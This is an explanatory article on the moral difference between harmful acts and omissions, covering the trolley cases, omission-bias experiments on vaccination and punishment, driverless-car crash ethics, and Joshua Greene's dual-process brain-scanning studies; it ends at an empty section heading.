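# Acts, omissions and machine-caused harm: moral judgement and Joshua Greene's dual-process research

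## What is the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one?

An act causes an outcome by doing something, such as holding a swimmer's head under water until they drown, while an omission lets an outcome happen by not doing something, such as standing on the bank with a lifebelt and not throwing it to a drowning swimmer. People usually judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, and often prefer it when they have to choose between the two. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias, although it may or may not be a mistake.

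Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, short imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. Philosophers invented the best-known ones, about runaway trolleys, to find the principles behind their own convictions. In 2001 the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and his colleagues began to publish experiments in which volunteers answered such dilemmas inside a brain scanner. The same dilemmas now appear in arguments about driverless cars, where a machine controls whether the car swerves or stays on course.

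### The tram driver, the judge and the bystander

The trolley cases go back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he produces the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

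Foot distinguished the tram driver from the judge by what each does to the five. A driver who fails to steer away runs five men over. He will kill somebody whatever he does, so his duties not to injure people conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. If the judge refuses to frame anybody, the mob kills the five hostages, and he fails to rescue them but does not kill them. He therefore has to choose between killing one and letting five die, and Foot held that the duty not to injure people (a negative duty) is in general stricter than the duty to help them (a positive duty). In her article this is the judge's choice, although retellings often give it to the tram driver. She also described a choice that involves no killing, in which doctors withhold a massive dose of a scarce drug from one patient because five others could each survive on a fifth of it.

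In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) then gave the decision to a bystander instead of the driver. In this case, which she called Bystander at the Switch, the trolley's brakes fail and the driver faints. A passer-by can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman instead of five. Because she isn't driving the trolley, she would be letting the five die if she did nothing, whereas she would kill the one if she threw the switch. The judge faces the same choice, yet Thomson believed that the bystander may turn the trolley, so a rule against killing one to save five could not be the whole explanation.

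Thomson's other case takes place on a footbridge above the track. A man heavy enough to stop the trolley is leaning over the railing, and a small shove would send him down in front of it, killing him but saving the five. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case said the shove would be wrong. She had already written about the shove, and about a passenger who takes over from the driver, in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Researchers now generally call the two cases Switch and Footbridge. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene reports that most philosophers, and most of the people psychologists have tested, accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man.

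### Acts, means and personal harm

Throwing the switch and pushing are both acts, so the difference between acts and omissions doesn't explain that split, even though the cases come out of a debate about killing and letting die. Two other distinctions separate the cases, and both are easy to confuse with the one between acting and not acting.

Foot wrote about allowing harm rather than about omissions. In her sense, an agent allows a harm when a train of events is already under way and the agent could stop it but does not. She thought that allowing of this kind involves an omission, but that not every omission is a case of allowing. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance, for example, spoils it himself rather than allowing somebody else to spoil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example of letting harm happen through an action, in which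 a benefactor lets a starving child die by telephoning her attorney to cancel a payment. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Thomson noticed that the tram driver is also an awkward case, because if he does not steer away he kills five people, and his killing them consists in "just sitting there, doing nothing". In most experiments the difficulty does not arise, because the agent who brings about the harm moves and the agent who lets it happen does not.

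Whether someone intends a death is separate from whether they cause it or fail to prevent it. A man may let a child drown because he wants to inherit the child's fortune, and a motorist may kill a pedestrian she never saw.

A harm is a means if the agent's plan needs it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan would work without it. Foot pointed out that if the man on the track finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and clings on while the tram goes by, the driver "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge's plan, by contrast, requires a dead culprit, so if the hanging fails, he must find another way to kill the man. Thomson similarly suggested imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander at the switch can still save the five, but the person on the footbridge cannot, because nothing is left to stop the trolley.

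This distinction belongs to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. One might object that the footbridge plan needs only the man's body, not his death. Foot ridiculed this kind of reply by imagining cave explorers who dynamite a fat man out of the entrance and protest that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". But she admitted that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to a plan to count as part of it.

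A person can use a death as a means to an end by letting it happen. In Foot's example, someone considers feeding a beggar but decides against it because medical researchers need bodies. He lets the beggar die and intends the death. An agent can also use a victim without going near him. In Thomson's variant of Switch, the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander throws the same switch as before, but now she can save the five only if the man is there.

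Greene uses the term "personal harm" for harm that is "up close and personal", such as a push, as opposed to harm done at a distance with a switch. His early experiments relied on this contrast, but he and his colleagues later replaced it with the narrower idea of personal force, meaning harm that the agent delivers with his or her own muscles. Physical contact is a related but distinct idea. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) point out in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* that a dilemma can be personal in Greene's sense without contact, and can involve contact without being personal.

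These three psychologists wrote a set of cases that separates the distinctions from one another. The table compares three of their lever cases with Switch and Footbridge. In every case, five people on the track are in danger, and one person dies if the five survive.

| Case | What the agent does | Act or omission | Means or side effect | Contact with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turns the trolley onto a side track where one person stands | Act | Side effect | No |
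| Footbridge | Pushes a man off the bridge so that his body stops the trolley | Act | Means | Yes |
| Trapdoor lever | Pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge, for the same purpose | Act | Means | No |
| Lever left alone | Does not pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, so that his body stops the trolley | Omission | Means | No |
| Diverting lever | Pulls a lever that redirects the trolley and also happens to drop a man in its new path | Act | Side effect | No |

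Switch and Footbridge have the same entry in the third column but different entries in the next two. In both dilemmas, refusing to act is an omission that lets five people die, so a general reluctance to act cannot by itself explain why a person would throw the switch but not push someone off the footbridge.

Cushman and colleagues asked 332 people to rate cases like these on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. On average, they rated pulling the trapdoor lever 0.70 points less permissible than leaving a lever alone so that the man fell, and 0.50 points less permissible than pulling the diverting lever, which differs only in that the death is a side effect. They rated pushing the man 1.07 points less permissible than dropping him by lever. Each distinction affected people's judgements when the others were held constant. The sizes of these gaps are specific to this story and varied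 a good deal across the others the researchers used.

### What "utilitarian" and "deontological" mean here

Experimenters use two terms from moral philosophy to describe people's answers to such dilemmas. Deontology, as Greene describes it, emphasizes moral rules, which deontologists usually express as rights and duties. Deontologists care about consequences but think that morality sometimes forbids the action with the best ones. Consequentialism is the view that an action's moral value depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures consequences by the well-being of everyone they affect, counting each person equally.

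In the experiments, a utilitarian judgement is one that approves of the option that saves more lives, and a deontological judgement is one that rejects harming one person to save more, whatever the person's reasons for answering that way. Greene, who writes "consequentialist" where many experimenters write "utilitarian", defines both kinds of judgement by the conclusions characteristic of each school, and says that a judgement's kind is largely independent of who makes it. He gives the example of Thomson, who bases her ethics on rights. Her verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley still counts as consequentialist, because a consequentialist can justify it easily and a deontologist can do so only with more difficulty. Conversely, a surgeon who refuses to cut up one healthy visitor to provide organs for five patients makes a deontological judgement, although many consequentialists would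 also refuse and could explain why.

Foot would send the tram towards the one man but forbid the judge to frame anybody. An experimenter would score her first answer as utilitarian and her second as deontological, though both follow from her single view about injuring and aiding. Most volunteers have no such theory. Someone who refuses to push may be respecting a right, recoiling from the thought of the push, or unwilling to get involved, and the experimenter records the same answer in each case. Greene argues that the two kinds of answer come from two kinds of psychological process, and that deontological philosophy grew out of one of them, but that is a hypothesis for the experiments to test and not part of the definition of either kind of answer.

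### Where the question arises for a machine

Suppose the brakes of an empty driverless car fail as it approaches a crossing with five pedestrians in its path. The car will kill them if the software keeps it going straight, but if the software turns it, it will kill one person at the edge of the road instead. That person's death would be a side effect, because turning would save the five even if nobody were standing there. No human being touches anyone either, which leaves the question about acts and omissions. That question comes up when the car reaches the crossing, when engineers design it, and when a government decides whether to allow it on the road.

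Whether going straight at the crossing is an omission depends on whether the car is more like Thomson's bystander, who would let five people die, or Foot's driver, who would kill them. In *The New Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that we already treat ordinary driving like the case of Foot's driver. A motorist whose car skids towards a pedestrian, and who is too frightened to swerve, does harm without moving, because people regard the car as an extension of the driver's body. Nobody has quite that relation to a driverless car. Some philosophers whom Woollard discusses place such machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents, while another, Christian List, thinks that a car could in principle make moral judgements. Woollard suspects that existing concepts may not settle the matter, in which case society might have to decide by convention whether to attribute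 what the car does to a human being or to the car itself. She does, however, reject the view that a car that rolls on over a trapped pedestrian is not doing harm.

Engineers face the choice at the crossing long before the car does. Self-driving cars cannot be perfectly safe, as Nyholm (2018) observes in *The ethics of crashes with self‐driving cars*, so somebody has to program them for crashes. We may forgive a human driver for a bad split-second decision, but according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, programmers do not have that excuse. They also cannot leave the switch alone, as a bystander can. "Keep straight" is as much an instruction as "turn", and Woollard notes that requiring engineers to write one demands no more action from them than requiring the other. So even if going straight is an omission by the car, it may result from an act by the people who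 chose the rule. Engineers can also omit things themselves. If the car learns to drive from examples and they never consider a case like this one when they choose the examples, its behaviour at the crossing depends on something they left undone.

A government deciding whether to license driverless cars is choosing between roads with human drivers and roads with driverless cars, not between the five pedestrians and the one. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 600. Licensing the cars is an act, and some of the 600 would have lived if human drivers had stayed at the wheel. If the government withholds the licence, it leaves the roads as they are and fails to prevent 400 deaths. It can also attach conditions to the licence. Woollard considers a condition that nobody may put a driverless car on the road unless its designers have made it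 minimise traffic deaths whenever possible. That condition would determine what our car does at the crossing, but a licence without it would not. Someone could consistently hold that the car should keep straight and kill the five, and also that the government should license it because it will kill fewer people over the year.

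## How much worse do people judge a harmful act than a harmful omission, and why?

Psychologists began to measure omission bias around 1990, with stories about salad dressing, traffic accidents and vaccines. Researchers usually write two versions of a story, one with an act and one with an omission, and keep the harm and the motive the same in both.

### The tennis player and the runaway train

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who has reached a final against the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, and Lendl orders it and gets a stomach ache. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted, and John says nothing, although he knows a warning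 would change Lendl's mind. The students read the endings side by side, rated how immoral John was in each and explained why.

Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a witness named Ellen wants to protect the man who caused a car accident, and either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated her silence as less bad than the lie, and none rated it as worse. About a third of the students saw no difference in each story. Among those who did see one, it ranged from 1 to 70 points on a 100-point scale and averaged 28.

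A man who speaks up to harm his rival may want the harm more than a man who merely takes advantage of his luck. So in a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing in both endings, but in one of them Lendl orders it before he speaks. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still judged the recommendation to be worse. None judged the silence to be worse. Ten of 33 is a much smaller share than 65%, but the researchers had also left out the outcome and changed how they asked the question, so we cannot tell from the drop how much of the original difference came from intention.

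The same people also read about Sam, a mechanic who is alone in a switching station when a train starts to roll downhill. Three men are working at the bottom of one track and two at the bottom of the other, and Sam can switch the train or leave it. Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it rolling towards them, and nobody thought the opposite. Opinion was split when the train ended up heading for the two men. Ten people thought better of Sam if he had switched it there, and nine if he had left it on that course. Only two people preferred leaving three men in danger to switching the train towards two, so most people in this experiment did not let their dislike of acting outweigh an extra life. In standard sacrificial dilemmas, the option that saves more lives also requires an act, as Baron and Goodwin (2020) point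 out in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, so a statistical model called CNI tries to estimate the preference for inaction separately.

### How many deaths would a reluctant parent accept?

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) asked participants to make a choice themselves instead of judging other people. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They then gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who only wanted to keep the child alive would accept any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) reports that most people answered well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would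 accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

Suppose a country has 100,000 children. Without a vaccine, flu kills 100 of them, or 10 in 10,000. With a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, 70 die instead. If every parent refused any vaccine that kills more than 5 in 10,000, they would refuse this one, and 30 more children would die. This limit causes the most extra deaths, almost 50, when the vaccine's death rate is just above 5 in 10,000. A parent with this limit in effect treats one death from the vaccine as being as bad as two from flu. If every parent accepted no risk at all, they would refuse even a vaccine that killed 1 in 10,000, and 90 more children would die. The limit of 5 in 10,000 does no harm if the vaccine kills fewer than that, because parents accept it, or if it kills more than 10 in 10,000, because refusing is then safer.

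Much of the reluctance to vaccinate seems to come from the fact that the vaccine may kill some children who would have survived the flu. When the researchers told people that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, the bias fell sharply. Baron and Ritov mention a similar objection to seeding hurricanes (treating a storm to change it). Even if seeding reduced the total harm, the storm would hurt different people, and those who decided to seed it would be responsible. People were also more reluctant to vaccinate when told that some children belonged to a special risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children.

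Critics doubt that the vaccine studies show a general dislike of acting. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb argued that the measures in earlier studies could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they did not. In their data, people's choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some towards the vaccine and others away from it.

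An experiment by Spranca and colleagues also suggests that only a minority of people prefer a more harmful omission. Participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that would remove this risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. They rated doing nothing above the treatment in only 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing in 2%. Baron and Ritov replied to the critics in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reporting new evidence of the bias from methods they considered appropriate. They accepted that people differ a great deal and that some even have a bias towards action, but argued that omission bias is a reason for concern even if only a substantial minority show it.

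Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) studied attitudes to a real vaccine in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias in their answers to hypothetical questions tended to be more resistant to the real vaccine. But the magazine's readers are hardly typical parents, and a mother's existing distrust of the vaccine may have influenced her answers.

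### The size of the difference

People who see two endings side by side may notice what the experimenter is varying and decide they ought to judge the endings differently. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They registered their plan in advance and made sure people understood the stories before answering.

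The difference remained. Among people who read that John's trick had worked, the average immorality rating was 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Most people did not excuse him for keeping quiet. Jamison and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings. Cohen's d was 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.45 would mean that a randomly chosen reader of the recommending version would judge John more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the silent version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the versions.

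Jamison and colleagues put the original effects at 1.21 and 1.46, but this does not mean the effect has since shrunk by two thirds. The 1991 article did not give average ratings, so the replicators estimated the effects from the number of students who rated one ending as worse than the other. Students who compare endings directly may also agree on which is worse even if they think the difference is small.

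For a broader estimate, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was 0.45 in Hedges' g, a measure almost the same as Cohen's d. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from slight to fairly large. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, which fits the mixed results on vaccination. The researchers found signs in some tests that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

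The difference extends beyond killing and stomach aches. *Omissions and byproducts across moral domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) tested twelve offences, including ones involving sex, food, property and group loyalty, and people rated the omission as less wrong than the act in every case.

### Causation and intention

Many of Spranca's students said John's silence had not caused the stomach ache, or had done less to cause it. "John doesn't plant the seed", one of them wrote, "he just lets it grow." Of 26 students who judged his silence less bad and answered clearly, 22 said he played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their ratings. Of 15 who judged the two endings equally bad, 9 said his causal role was the same and gave this as their reason. Spranca and colleagues thought the first group had the wrong idea of causation for a moral question.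 In their view, the moral question depends on whether John could have prevented the stomach ache by choosing differently, and he could have done so in either ending.

Judgements of causation are strongly linked to moral judgements, but each may influence the other. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, review experiments in which two people each take a pen from a cup and no pens are left. Participants say that the person who broke a rule by taking a pen did more to cause the shortage, although both did the same thing. So a student might call recommending the dressing more of a cause because they already think it is worse.

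A story about a soldier helps show what people mean by causing. The soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, he is blocking the antenna by standing next to it, and he doesn't move. He stays still in both endings, yet 14 of 27 people judged blocking the antenna worse, and none judged it better. If he hadn't been there, the message would have arrived in the second ending but not in the first. Baron and Ritov similarly concluded in a 2004 article that omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on action and inaction as such.

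Intention explains part of the difference, at least when people see only one version of events. Those who read that John had recommended the dressing were surer that he meant to harm Lendl than those who read that he had kept quiet (d = 0.28), and the gap was larger for Ellen (d = 0.58). This inference is sensible, since we can usually learn more about what a person wants from an act than from an omission. But ten people judged the recommendation worse even though they had agreed that John's intention was the same. The train story is also evidence that intention is not the whole explanation. If people simply thought that Sam meant the result more when he threw the switch, we would expect them to have praised him for switching towards two men about as often as they condemned him for switching towards three, but they did not.

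### What is normal and what is forbidden

Another explanation comes from norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. They held that people react more strongly to an outcome when its cause is abnormal, because they can easily imagine the normal course of events instead. On this view, acting counts as abnormal because people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. In the best-known example, described in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020), two investors lose the same amount of money, one after switching shares and the other after deciding not to switch. People expect the one who switched to feel more regret.

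Norm theory predicts that acting makes good results look better and bad results look worse. Baron and Ritov tested this in 1994 by asking 62 students to compare two such investors. When both investors had ended up with the worse shares, 68% thought that the one who had not switched would feel better than the one who had. When both had ended up with the better shares, only 39% thought so. The even split over Sam's switching the train towards two men is consistent with this result, although norm theory would predict a clear majority in his favour. In their 2004 article, Baron and Ritov did find a bias towards whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain omission bias.

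Regret is also a poor explanation for how people judge the tennis story. Jamison and colleagues expected people to think that John would regret recommending the dressing more than keeping quiet. If anything, people thought the reverse, perhaps because a man who wants his rival to fall ill might regret not doing more to cause it.

The evidence is better for another sense of "norm", a rule about what people must or must not do. Societies have more rules against harmful acts than rules requiring people to prevent harm, and several students in Spranca's study appealed to such rules. One thought that Ellen should have spoken up but had a right "to mind her own business". The law often makes the same distinction. Baron and Ritov note that American courts held drug companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm that followed when companies failed to produce a vaccine.

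### Punishment and strategy

People may also prefer omissions because they expect to avoid punishment for them. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban tested this in *The omission strategy* (2011) with a game played for real money. One player, the owner, has a dollar. Another, the taker, has 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker lets the time run out, 15 cents disappear, the taker gets 85 cents and the owner gets nothing. Both players end up with less than if the taker had taken 90 cents, so a taker who cared only about money would never let the time run out.

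When nobody could punish the takers, 28% of them let the time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's payment, 51% let it run out. The researchers repeated the game with an option to split the dollar equally, and the possibility of punishment raised the share who waited from 21% to 49%. In the first game, waiting gave takers 85 cents before deductions. Third players deducted an average of 21 cents for taking 90 cents but only 14 cents for letting the time run out, so takers who waited ended up with slightly more. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing that amount. Few did, and third players punished that choice more severely than taking 90 cents.

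This is good evidence that people choose omissions partly to avoid punishment, but it doesn't explain why third players are more lenient towards omissions. One suggestion is that omissions are harder to prove, since a person who did nothing may not have noticed the problem. In this game, a taker who was too slow to respond would look the same as one who let the time run out on purpose. But when Spranca and colleagues varied only how easily onlookers could detect somebody taking a stranger's change, just 4 of 27 people thought the detectable version was worse. If difficulty of proof matters, it is probably through a habit that people carry over into cases where they know all the facts. The owners in DeScioli's game, who had lost the money, did not judge letting the time run out to be significantly less wrong than taking 90 cents.

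Handfield and colleagues considered a more practical reason, which is that it usually takes less effort to punish the person who acted than everyone who failed to act. When someone drops litter on a beach, one person dropped it but dozens failed to pick it up. The researchers built a game in which they could reverse this imbalance. In one version, one player can press a red button to gain 40 units of money, costing a victim 120, and two others can each press a green button to restore the victim's money at their own expense. The harm lasts only if the first player presses the red button and both of the others fail to help. In another version, the harm lasts only if two players act harmfully and one fails to help, so punishing the person who failed to help is the more efficient way to protect the group.

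Across experiments with 580 people, players still tended to punish acts more than omissions, even in the second version. Efficiency also influenced punishment, but less. Many players punished both, and were most likely to do so if they thought punishing both was equally fair. Those who thought it fairer to punish acts tended to punish acts more. These results do not show where people's views about fairness come from. Other researchers have looked for the source in brain activity and in how people learn to feel bad about certain actions.

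### Can people say what principle they are using?

People often give a reason for a moral judgement only after they have made it, so they may not know that they treat acts and omissions differently. Cushman, Young and Hauser, who wrote the lever cases, asked participants to explain why they had judged pairs of cases differently. Participants generally cited the difference between acting and not acting, and physical contact with the victim. They generally did not mention whether the harm was a means or a side effect, although their ratings followed that distinction too.

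This fits other findings. When Spranca's participants explained why one ending was worse than another, they most often said simply that one was an act and the other an omission. However, people do seem able to recognise the idea of direct harm when someone suggests it. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) described an official who breaks the rules to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, either by lowering that patient's priority score or by raising everyone else's. People tended to think lowering the patient's score was worse, and those who picked directness from a list as a reason for their judgement were more likely to think so.

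Many people state the distinction between acts and omissions and defend it, so omission bias is not just an unconscious reflex that they would disown if somebody pointed it out. Their stated reason may still be incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the soldier who blocks the antenna seems worse than the one who leaves it alone.

### When the difference shrinks or reverses

Doing nothing may be no excuse for somebody who had a duty to act. Some students who judged Ellen's silence to be as bad as her lie said that she had a duty to tell the truth. Handfield and colleagues give the example of plants that die because nobody waters them. Everybody failed to water them, but if Bob had promised to, people see his failure as the cause. Criminal law tends to punish omissions only in narrow circumstances, often when the accused has a particular relationship to the victim, such as parent to child.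 Yeung and colleagues found signs that a person's role affects the size of the difference in how people judge acts and omissions, but they had too few studies to be sure.

Inaction can also be the abnormal choice in some circumstances. In an experiment that Feldman and colleagues describe, when a previous loss had given the decision-maker a reason to change something, people expected less regret than usual from acting, and sometimes more regret from not acting. A football manager who keeps the same team after a heavy defeat and loses again, for example, might get little sympathy.

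It may matter whom the decision affects, but findings differ. *Scientific American* reported an experiment in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. But when Spranca and colleagues asked people to play a patient, a doctor or a public health official, the preference for doing nothing did not differ significantly between the roles, and its average was highest for the official.

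## What did Joshua Greene's trolley experiments find?

Most people approve of turning the trolley in Switch but disapprove of pushing the man in Footbridge, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five. Philosophers had looked for a principle to justify this difference, but Greene and his colleagues wanted to know what causes it.

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001) argued that people could not simply be following a rule against using someone as a means, because most people still accept turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, where the one man's body has to stop it. Other proposed principles had similar problems, yet nearly everybody agrees that throwing the switch is acceptable and pushing the man is not. Greene and his colleagues compared this to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to list all its rules. They proposed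 that the thought of pushing a man to his death arouses more emotion than the thought of throwing a switch, and that this emotion turns people against pushing him.

### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

The researchers tested this idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are more active. The readings are too noisy to compare just two dilemmas, so the team needed one set of cases like Switch and another like Footbridge. Greene (2009) recalled in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the team did not know which features of the two cases mattered and had to guess.

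Greene and his colleagues called a dilemma "personal" if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. They called every other moral dilemma "impersonal". Footbridge is personal, while Switch is impersonal because the bystander only redirects a trolley that is already a threat. The researchers said that such an agent has "edited" the harm but not "authored" it.

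The full set contained 60 dilemmas. The personal dilemmas included taking one person's organs to save five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included keeping the money from a lost wallet and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than the alternatives. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as choosing between a bus and a train.

Nine undergraduates took part in each of two experiments. They lay in a brain scanner, read the dilemmas on a screen and pressed a button to judge each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". They had up to 46 seconds to read and answer each dilemma, followed by at least 14 seconds for the blood flow in their brains to settle.

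The personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in parts of the brain that earlier studies had linked to emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. They produced less activity in some areas associated with working memory, the short-term holding of information in mind. In five of the seven areas identified in the first experiment, the researchers found no significant difference between impersonal moral dilemmas and non-moral choices, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The second experiment gave nearly the same results.

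The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. The researchers reasoned that someone who approves of the push has to overcome an automatic reaction against it and should therefore be slower. They compared this to the Stroop task, in which people hesitate to say "green" when they see the word "red" printed in green ink. As predicted, participants took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, and showed no such difference on the other dilemmas. The researchers took this as a strong sign that emotion influences moral judgement and does not merely accompany it, but Greene later accepted that a reanalysis had overturned the finding.

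Without the answer times, the 2001 experiments show that brain activity in 18 students differed between two sets of dilemmas. The active areas have more than one function, so their activity alone doesn't show that the difference was emotional. Greene and Young (2020), reviewing the field, now think that most of this activity came from a network that people use to imagine events that are not in front of them. Emotion may still be involved, since picturing a push vividly may be part of why people recoil from it. Elinor Amit and Greene found in 2012 that people who tend to think in images made fewer utilitarian judgements about difficult personal dilemmas. They also found that disrupting people's mental imagery made utilitarian judgements more common.

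### The crying baby

The 2001 experiments were mainly about why people refuse to push. In their next study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and his colleagues looked at what happens when people approve of a personal harm. They focused on difficult dilemmas, in which there is a good reason to do something horrible.

In the best-known example, you and a group of other people are hiding from enemy soldiers when your baby begins to cry. If the soldiers hear the crying, they will kill everyone, including the baby. You can prevent this only by smothering the baby. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, 60% of people choose to smother it. This case may divide people more evenly than the footbridge case partly because the baby will die whatever you do, whereas the man on the footbridge would be safe if you left him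 alone. Knowing that the victim would have died anyway also made Ritov and Baron's participants less reluctant to vaccinate.

The researchers again scanned people as they answered, and used the time each person took over a personal dilemma to judge how difficult they found it. Difficult dilemmas engaged brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control, the ability to hold back an immediate response and act on a goal or rule instead. One of these regions was the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper side of the front of the brain. In difficult dilemmas, it was more active when people gave a utilitarian answer than when they gave a deontological one. The amygdala, a small structure important in emotional learning, was also more active during personal dilemmas than impersonal ones.

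Greene and his colleagues concluded that people approve of smothering the baby by reasoning about the consequences, and that this reasoning competes with an emotional reaction against the act. Comparing answers within the same set of difficult dilemmas improved on the 2001 method, because the result did not depend on how the researchers had divided personal from impersonal dilemmas. In a later experiment that Greene and Young describe, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also became more active when the researchers told participants to consider only the outcomes. This makes it more likely that the activity reflects weighing lives and not just general effort.

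A scan still cannot show whether the brain activity produced the answer. People who had already decided to smother the baby might have worked harder to justify the decision to themselves, which would also show up on a scan.

### Looking for fives

If utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning, keeping people's minds busy should interfere with those answers. Greene, Morelli and colleagues tested this outside the scanner in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008), partly because the psychologist Liane Young had privately shown Greene the problem with the 2001 answer times.

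*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, describes the procedure, in which participants read dilemmas that people tend to disagree about and where a personal harm would bring a clear benefit. The text of each dilemma appeared one character at a time while a stream of digits moved across the screen below it. In one condition, participants only had to answer yes or no to the dilemma. In the other, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5, an extra task that psychologists call a cognitive load.

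Looking for fives slowed people's utilitarian answers but had no significant effect on the speed of their deontological ones, which if anything came slightly faster. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed the results dilemma by dilemma, so it was not due to a few unusual cases.

The extra task did not make utilitarian answers any rarer. This does not contradict the researchers' prediction that such answers would become slower, rarer or both. But it is awkward for the idea that reasoning and emotion compete, because if the digits interfere with reasoning, we might expect emotion to prevail more often. The researchers suggested that participants were determined to "push through" the distraction. Scientific American objected that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer.

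People may also have gone back to check the numbers in a dilemma after seeing a stream of irrelevant digits, because utilitarian answers often depend on numbers, such as five lives against one. Someone who thinks smothering a baby is simply wrong has no numbers to check. Scientific American proposed repeating the experiment with letters, colours or faces instead of digits.

Despite these doubts, the experiment is better evidence about causes than the scans, because the researchers controlled when people were distracted. It also fits some studies Greene cites, in which people who enjoy thinking hard, who tend to question their first answer to a puzzle or who have a larger working memory made more utilitarian judgements. Those studies are correlational, though, and such people may differ from others in further ways.

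### What is special about a push?

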